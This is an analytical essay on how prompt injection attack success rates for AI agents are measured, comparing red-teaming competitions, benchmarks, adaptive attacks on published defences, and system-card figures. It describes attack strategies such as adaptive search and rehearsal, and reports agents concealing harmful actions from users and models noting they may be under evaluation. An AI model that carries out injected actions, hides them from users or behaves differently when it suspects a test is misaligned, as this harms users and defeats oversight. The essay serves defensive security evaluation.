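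Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because real attackers rarely know as much about an agent's conversation and tools as the participants did. The team also asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run alongside their models. Both conditions favour the attacker, but the reported rates are averages over every attempt, including beginners' first guesses. A skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than 0.5% or 8.5%.

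The comparison between models is also uneven. The reported results exclude four scenarios from a trial round, leaving 37. Three models can't read images, so they faced only 29 of these and none with computer-use agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 16.2% in computer-use scenarios, compared with 8.9% for tool use, but it would rank as the most vulnerable model even without the computer-use scenarios. Most models ran with reasoning off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had it on.

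### The action and the reply

Two judges scored the attacks. The action judge (the paper's "tool judge") is a program that compares the agent's tool calls, commands or clicks with the target action. The reply judge (the paper's "prompt judge") is a language model that reads the agent's last turn and scores it from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. Every score has to exceed 7. The team took this threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data.

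Of the 41 scenarios, 32 use both judges, 7 use only the action judge and 2 use only the reply judge, presumably because the attacker's goal in those two concerns the reply itself. An innocent reply alone usually does not show that an attack succeeded. In one scenario, the user asks for a single pack of coffee and the attacker wants the agent to choose three. An agent that chose the single pack passed the reply judge because it had nothing to hide, but failed the action judge because it had not carried out the attack.

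In the paper's sample criteria, "concealment" does not always require the agent to hide the action. In one coding scenario, the agent may openly report that it ran a command from a project file, and it gets the highest score if it presents this as helpful. It fails the criterion if it shows any suspicion of the instruction. Another sample criterion requires a false justification, so an agent that runs a destructive command and reports it neutrally fails, even though the user has received no warning.

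### The rate without concealment

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper gives a pass rate of about 16% for the action judge and about 53% for both judges. These can't be shares of the same total, because every attack that passes both judges also passes the action judge. The 53% must be the share of completed actions that also passed the reply judge. Multiplying the two figures confirms this, because it gives the published ASR:

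$$0.16 \times 0.53 \approx 0.085.$$

Gemini's ASR would rise from 8.5% to about 16% if every completed action counted, regardless of what the agent told the user. For the three Claude models, the equivalent rate is the published ASR divided by the share of completed actions that passed the reply judge.

| Model | Published ASR | Completed actions that passed the reply judge | ASR if every completed action counts |
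|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |

Without the reply judge, the ranking stays the same but the gaps shrink. Gemini's ASR is about 8 times that of Opus 4.5, compared with 17 times in the published results, and Haiku 4.5's is about 1.5 times, compared with 2.6. Some of Opus's advantage therefore comes from what it told the user after it had already taken the harmful action.

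A competition without the reply judge would probably have produced higher rates than those in the last column. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to have it judged, so if the agent took the action but then admitted it, they had good reason to revise the text first. Attempts revised for this reason seem to count as failures in the 16%, since otherwise multiplying by that figure would not give a rate per attempt. Without the reply judge, participants could also have concentrated on the action instead of having to control the reply as well.

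### When concealment matters

The reply comes after the action, so an honest reply can't prevent the action, but it may help the user to undo it. Let $a$ be the rate of completed actions, $c$ the share of them that the agent conceals, and $r$ the share of the harm that a revealing reply lets the user avoid. If every completed action would otherwise do the same harm, the ASR weighted by harm is

$$a\,[1 - r(1-c)].$$

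This is the published ASR when $r = 1$ and the rate of completed actions when $r = 0$. When $r = 0.5$, it is about 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3% for Opus 4.5.

For the email about the contract deadline, $r$ could be close to 1, because a user who learns of the message in time can still meet the deadline. Similarly, a developer can restore a test before anyone relies on it. Requiring concealment makes sense for these goals, since the attack achieves little if the user notices. It also makes sense for a backdoor in a program, which becomes more useful to the attacker the longer it stays there.

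If the agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, the user cannot get it back. A user who learns that an access key has leaked can replace it, but perhaps not before the attacker has used it. For these goals, a success rate that counts only concealed attacks leaves out attacks that did most of their harm. The same is true if an agent works overnight and nobody reads its replies until morning.

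The competition's lead author argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) that going undetected is what enables real damage at scale. This is convincing for attacks that need time or repetition, but much less so for a single theft. The paper gives a better reason to watch the agent's reply, which is that users can't realistically inspect long logs of tool calls. That is a reason to report concealment separately, alongside the rate of completed actions, but not to count an attack as failed because the agent disclosed the action.

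### Attempts, submissions and determined attackers

In a chat, a participant tried a text on the agent and saw its response. The chat became a submission only if the participant then asked for it to be judged. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 chats, which the paper also calls attempts, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The published success rates for each model are calculated per chat.

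Participants submitted only a quarter of their chats. The other three quarters count as failures, although no judge saw them and some may have been successes that participants did not bother to submit. The success rate among submissions may instead be too high, because participants chose which attempts to submit after reading the response. Even so, 87% of submissions failed, so many participants probably submitted attempts they were unsure about.

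Both figures average over individual attempts by people of very different skill, so neither is the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. Such an attacker needs only one success and can learn from every failure. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and an attacker who starts with it has much better odds than one who has to discover it.

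The paper includes two other measures that are closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of 2,679 successful attacks that worked when the team replayed them | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Each replayed attack had already succeeded against at least one of the 13 models. Of these attacks, 344 had originally beaten Gemini and only 44 had beaten Opus 4.5, so this measure depends on which models the attacks were taken from. The 44 Opus attacks worked on 44–81% of replays against each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Attacks that succeeded once in the competition didn't reliably work again, even when the team replayed the same text against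 the same model.

All the successful attacks on Opus 4.5 came from 35% of the scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on the model, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of scenarios would have had at least one. Uneven effort explains part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others, so an attacker's chance against Opus depends heavily on what they want it to do.

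Dziemian's post notes that successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate. This shows that the models remained vulnerable throughout, but not that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because the team removed only exact duplicates for each model and scenario. A participant who changed one word in a working attack could record another success.

An earlier Gray Swan competition, which did not require concealment, shows how misleading a rate per attempt can be. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks, or about 3.3%. A benchmark built from that data had an ASR near 100% against every agent tested. The Arena's rate per attempt was similar, at 3.2%, but its models and scenarios were different, so the similarity doesn't mean that concealment had no effect.

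Tests that measure success within a fixed number of attempts better approximate a persistent attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on another Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 4.7% for one very strong attack and 63% within 100 attempts. Newer models resist attacks better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an ASR of 0.2% for one attempt against Opus 5 and 2.0% within 15 on a different benchmark. These rates can't replace the Arena's 0.5%, because the attacks came from different sources.

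### INFUSE and its two verdicts

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also scores each run in two ways, but it reports the results separately and doesn't require concealment. The researchers had 19 models carry out 40 software tasks from a command line in a sealed-off environment. They planted instructions from 56 attacks in places such as files, settings and terminal output, which gave 26,220 runs without defences. A rule-based check looked for concrete traces, such as a changed password file. GPT-4o mini read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. On average across the models, GPT-4o mini judged 19.6% of runs compromised, and the rule-based check flagged 15.4%.

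The two methods often disagree about which runs were compromised, though the difference between them looks small. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues count the runs that each method flagged, including runs with defences. Their counts can be used to apply four different success rules.

| A run counts as compromised if | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| both methods flag it | 12.8% |
| the rules flag it | 15.3% |
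| the model judge flags it | 21.1% |
| either method flags it | 23.6% |

The team inspected 50 disagreements between the judge and the rules. When only the judge flagged a run, the agent had typically started on the attacker's goal without producing the expected trace. When only the rules flagged a run, the agent had typically done something that matched them but that it would have done anyway. This suggests that the judge is better at detecting whether the attacker influenced the agent, and the rules are better at detecting whether the attack was completed.

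But the judge makes too many errors for its overall rate to be reliable. In a sample that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 runs they considered compromised and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 151. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the average, as in the judge-error formula, so they are easy to overlook. The sample included extra runs on which judges had disagreed, so these error rates don't apply directly to the full set. A committee of three models agreed with the human labels much more closely than GPT-4o mini alone did.

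The choice of method changes how some models rank. Llama 3.2 3B has a higher rate than GPT-5.4 by the judge's verdicts (29.9% against 12.6%) but a lower one by the rules (16.2% against 19.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate by the judge's verdicts, at 3.2%, but its rate by the rules is 11.4%. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn against reading the 3.2% as resistance, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short.

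Concealment explains little of the gap between INFUSE's averages and the Arena's much lower rates, as GPT-5's results show. In the Arena, GPT-5 took the harmful action in only about 1–3% of attempts, before the reply judge had any effect. In INFUSE, the rules found the attacker's traces in 25.8% of GPT-5's runs. Some of INFUSE's attacks call for small changes that look like routine maintenance, such as lowering a version number. The harness probably matters too, since only 22.4% of successful attacks worked again when the team replayed them in Claude Code and Codex with the same models.

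### How the headline rates lose their conditions

Dziemian writes in the post that an attack counted only if the agent acted and hid the action, although the paper exempts seven scenarios from any test of the reply. Dziemian also warns that a 0.5% success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But that rate applies only to attacks, and most inputs are not attacks. If an agent reads 2,000 emails a day and two contain attacks like those in the Arena, on average one attack would succeed every 100 days. Applying the rate to all 2,000 emails would give ten successes a day.

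*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose staff contributed to the Arena paper, does not mention concealment. The omission barely affects its main point, that participants broke every model, because an attack that passed both judges would also pass the action judge alone. It would matter more if CAISI had quoted attack success rates. INFUSE's introduction also omits concealment, and it describes the Arena's targets as including frontier systems "with deployed defenses", although the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters.

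OpenClaw's documentation is more careful. It quotes the 0.5% and 8.5% with the models' names and adds that the competition scored "execution plus concealment", so readers can tell that the rates exclude actions the agent revealed. However, it lists the rates under direct prompt injection, while the Arena tested only indirect injection. It also describes the risk from "organic attacks" as a low single-digit ASR and contrasts them with adaptive attacks. This describes the competition poorly, because participants revised their texts to win prizes.

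Even when reported with its concealment condition, the 0.5% may be the wrong figure for many OpenClaw owners. An agent that handles mail while its owner is asleep can do harm before anyone reads the reply. For that owner, the 2.1% of attempts in which Opus 4.5 took the harmful action is more relevant.

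## Fixed attacks, new attacks and repeated attempts

Participants in the Arena could rewrite a failed text and try again. Many other tests try a few fixed texts once each, which takes little effort but measures only how well an agent resists existing attacks. Letting the attacker write new texts or make more attempts can raise the attack success rate (ASR) from almost 0% to almost 100%, with no change to the agent.

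### A government test from January 2025

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, found a large effect of this kind in an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The staff used AgentDojo, corrected some of its bugs and added their own attacker goals. The rates are out of date because the model is two years old, but the design helps to separate several effects that a single ASR combines.

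The staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute used a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace to develop new attacks, then tested them on user tasks they had held back. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not used during development.

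The added goals were remote code execution, mass theft of data, such as all of a user's cloud files, and personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet that day. For remote code execution, CAISI gave the agent a command line in a container that stood for the user's computer, and the attacker wanted the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address. CAISI reports that the agent often complied, but doesn't give an overall ASR with and without these goals. It attributes the rise from 11% to 81% to the new attack texts, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of adding goals.

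Another result puts a limit on that effect for code execution. On a set of five goals, one of which was to run a malicious script, the average ASR was 57%. If the script goal succeeded in $x$ percent of trials, the average for the other four was

$$\frac{5 \times 57 - x}{4}.$$

CAISI describes the script's success rate as high. Even if it was 100%, the other four rates would average 46%, so including code execution raised the average by at most 11 points, compared with 70 points for the new texts. A study that excluded malware as an outcome would have reported a fairly similar rate and missed one of the most harmful results. CAISI makes the same point about large-scale data theft, which rarely succeeded but would do great damage if it did.

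The staff then tried each attack on the five goals 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. By the repeated-trial formula, a case with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 93% chance of at least one success in 25. Much of the remaining 20% must therefore come from cases where the attack almost never works. Repeating the same text helps little in those cases, though revising it might help more.

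CAISI also contributed to the Arena, a later test with newer models.

### Twelve defences and a persistent attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Eight of the 12 were tested on AgentDojo, two were tested on prompt injection without an agent, and two protect chat models against jailbreaks.

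Of these eight defenses, spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen text for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the outside text must have caused them, so MELON raises an alarm.

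The attack methods needed different levels of access. One needs the model's internal values, and the team used it only against a jailbreak defence. Another needs the model's output probabilities, because it scores each text partly by how likely the model is to produce the attacker's chosen words. The team used this method on all four defences outside AgentDojo. The automated search on AgentDojo needs only the system's responses, although for the detectors the attacker also saw the confidence score. In this search, one language model proposed new texts and another graded the results, for up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

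The table gives results for two of the models. "Fixed" is the ASR for AgentDojo's standard attack text, and "adaptive" is the share of cases in which the search succeeded within 800 attempts. The median covers only successful searches.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Adaptive | Median attempts | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | Adaptive | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
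| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

Meta SecAlign's reported ASR on AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2%, but it rose to 96% under the search. The four defences outside AgentDojo did no better. For example, the attack on StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, succeeded in every case the team tried.

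Comparing the adaptive rates with the original claims can exaggerate the effect of adaptation, because some of the original tests used other models. The fixed column avoids this problem. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting already let through 28% of the standard attacks, so the search accounts for only 71 of the 99 points in the adaptive rate.

The GPT-5 Mini results show a different weakness of fixed tests. The standard text never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. Under the adaptive search, spotlighting lowered the ASR from 75% to 47%, a large fall for a method that Nasr and colleagues say offers no improvement in robustness. They expect a larger budget to raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested. The lower rate may still be useful to a firm whose attackers give up early.

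Protect AI's detector sometimes removed the secret that the attacker wanted to steal, and Nasr and colleagues excluded those goals when calculating the attack success rate (ASR) against it. That may explain why GPT-5 Mini appears more vulnerable with the detector (81%) than without it (75%). If they had counted those goals as failed attacks, the ASR with the detector would have been lower.

They also excluded CaMeL and similar defences, in which the agent plans its actions before reading outside text, because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen cases. They add that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce the agent's usefulness. It was fair not to make 800 attempts per case against them, but the finding therefore covers only defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, not those that limit what a misled model can do.

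Competition participants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that overlapped with the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. But few of the participants' submissions worked. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded. As in the Arena, a defence can stop nearly every attempt and still fail when many people attack it.

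### How much an attacker can know and try

A defender could reply that no stranger gets 800 private runs of a firm's email assistant and a description of its defences. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist injections, makes a related objection to earlier work in which the attacker can change any part of the agent's surroundings, because this "overstates the attacker's capabilities". That objection is about where the attacker can write, but the same reasoning applies to what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get.

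Nasr and colleagues defend their choice by citing a long-standing security rule that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows its design and has plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors does not provide real security.

Many people who build defences accept at least part of this. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the deployed defence and can optimise against it, and they observe that disputes about whether a defence works are often disputes about the threat model. *AttriGuard* (2026), another defence, gives its attacker a written description of the defence, feedback on which tool calls it blocked, and 200 attempts per case. Other tests give the attacker less. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026) has a small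 budget and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. In *AutoPI* (2026), the attacker also sees a record of what the agent did, but doesn't know which defences are in place.

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, and an iterative-adaptive attacker revises the text after watching the target respond. The knowledge is often easy to get, since anyone can read a published paper or install an open-source agent. It is harder to make repeated attempts against one employee's mailbox without being caught.

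One test by Nasr and colleagues isolates the effect of knowing how the defence works. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search had a 76% success rate when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker had the paper and the implementation. Keeping the design secret would have stopped some attacks, but most would have succeeded anyway.

Half of the successful searches finished within the median number of attempts, so limiting attackers to that number would halve the ASR. An attacker limited to 14 attempts would have succeeded in about 50% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, while one limited to 110 attempts would have succeeded in about 36% against GPT-5 Mini with MELON. The defenders' reply is therefore much stronger for the second system.

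An attacker could also rehearse on their own copy of the product and send the firm only the text that worked. The useful figure is then how often a rehearsed text works on a mailbox the attacker has never seen. Nasr and colleagues scored each text on the same case they had used to develop it, so their rates don't measure this. CAISI's 81% comes closer because its staff tested on user tasks they had held back, but it covers only a 2024 model. The Arena's replays suggest that rehearsal works far less well on some later models, since only 2.5% of attacks that had succeeded, mostly against other models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

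*SecPO* (2026), which proposes a defence that trains a model against attacks that adapt to it, also used 80 AgentDojo cases and up to 800 attempts. It reports how much the successful attacks cost, and that amount is unlikely to stop an attacker.

| Agent | ASR | Median attempts | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 81.3% | 13 | $0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta SecAlign | 78.8% | 53 | $2.56 |
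| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 8.8% | 96 | $13.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 29 | $1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 29 | $0.91 |

The costs exclude failed searches, and the medians for SecPO and GPT-5.5 are based on only seven and nine successes. Even so, two of the five agents resisted about 90% of these attacks despite the large budget, so a persistent attacker doesn't always succeed. Meta SecAlign barely lowered the ASR but made a successful attack about six times as expensive, which the ASR alone would not show.

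A large budget does not guarantee a strong attack, either. GPT-5.5's ASR on BrowseSafe++ reached 65% within 64 attempts, and 29% for state-changing goals, which are closer to AgentDojo's. Both are well above the 11.3% that 800 attempts produced here. The pages, tools and goals differed, but so did the attack methods. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared two methods on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An attack from a public toolkit succeeded in two scenarios, and more turns didn't seem to help. The paper's own attack succeeded in six within 25 queries. A defence may therefore survive an adaptive attack because the attack was weak.

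### Rates in laboratories' own reports

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. The test conditions can affect a card's prompt injection figures as much as the model does. In the Arena results for Claude Opus 5, the attack success rate was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, a tenfold difference due only to the number of attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, says in its summary that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The summary's results on agents come from tests without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Leaving these out is right for comparing two models, but a customer whose product includes them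 might see a lower attack success rate.

The word "safeguards" can also be misread. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model with different restrictions on cybersecurity and biology requests. Those restrictions target misuse by the customer, so knowing whether they are on is of little use in judging protection against an attack in a stranger's email.

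Help Net Security also reports that both versions generated statements that they might be under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If an agent ignores an injection partly because the scenario looks like a test, the measured ASR will be too low. This seems especially likely with fixed attacks from a well-known benchmark, although the report doesn't link these statements to prompt injection tests.

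*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in which the attacker was another copy of the model and could not see the defender's reasoning. Argon resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries (13% ASR) and 66% at the maximum budget (34% ASR). It was the most robust model in the comparison under these conditions. The gap between its 34% and Opus 5's 2.0% does not show that Argon is far weaker, because Opus 5 faced 15 attempts from a different attacker on different cases.

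*AutoPI* reports its results by number of attempts for this reason. Its attacker knows the scenario and can try many times. The paper calls this threat model "deliberately permissive" and notes that one leading AI company takes the same approach in its adaptive tests of coding and computer use. A permissive test is useful for finding out whether any attack works. A firm would also need the success rate for the first attempt to estimate the risk from one email.

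### New cases without a stronger attacker

An ASR can also rise because the test includes different kinds of attack, even if nobody adapts the attack texts to the model. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. Some dimensions describe the injected text itself, such as whether the user can see it or whether it takes effect only under a stated condition. Others describe how it relates to the user's task, such as whether it concerns the same topic and whether it adds an action or only changes the content of an expected one.

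When they applied this scheme to nine benchmarks, they found that most of the attacks were much the same kind, a single visible, readable instruction that takes effect unconditionally and leaves no lasting change in the agent. Of the 144 possible pairs of categories from different dimensions, 19 appeared in none of the benchmarks. A benchmark can therefore contain thousands of attacks and still test a narrow range of attack types.

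To see what the gaps might cause evaluations to miss, they took the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and paired each with one randomly chosen attacker goal. A language model then rewrote each case so that the attack was conditional, matched the topic of the user's task and only changed content. The model could edit the user's task as well as the injected text. They ran each original and rewritten case once. The table gives the ASR with no added defence.

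| Model | Original cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 17.5% |

Chang and colleagues warn against attributing these rises to the three properties. They call the comparison descriptive because the original and new cases can differ in the user's task, the attacker's goal and the rule for success. For instance, getting an agent to include a sentence in its answer may be easier than getting it to find and send a file, regardless of topic or condition.

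The samples are also small. Llama's rates are two and ten successes out of 40, and zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% (at 95% confidence). The team chose GPT-5.6 Luna partly because no attack had succeeded against it on the original cases, so its ASR could only stay the same or rise. The other two models give better evidence that the original cases missed something, though they are older.

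The new cases also test CaMeL on attacks that its guarantee mostly doesn't cover, since many of them try to alter content without adding an action. One of the 40 attacks succeeded against Luna with CaMeL, compared with seven without a defence, but Luna completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks with CaMeL. Some attacks may have failed because the agent never got far enough to produce the altered content, so a version of CaMeL that completed more tasks could also let more of these attacks through. With PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to remove suspected injections, three attacks succeeded and Luna completed 90% of the tasks.
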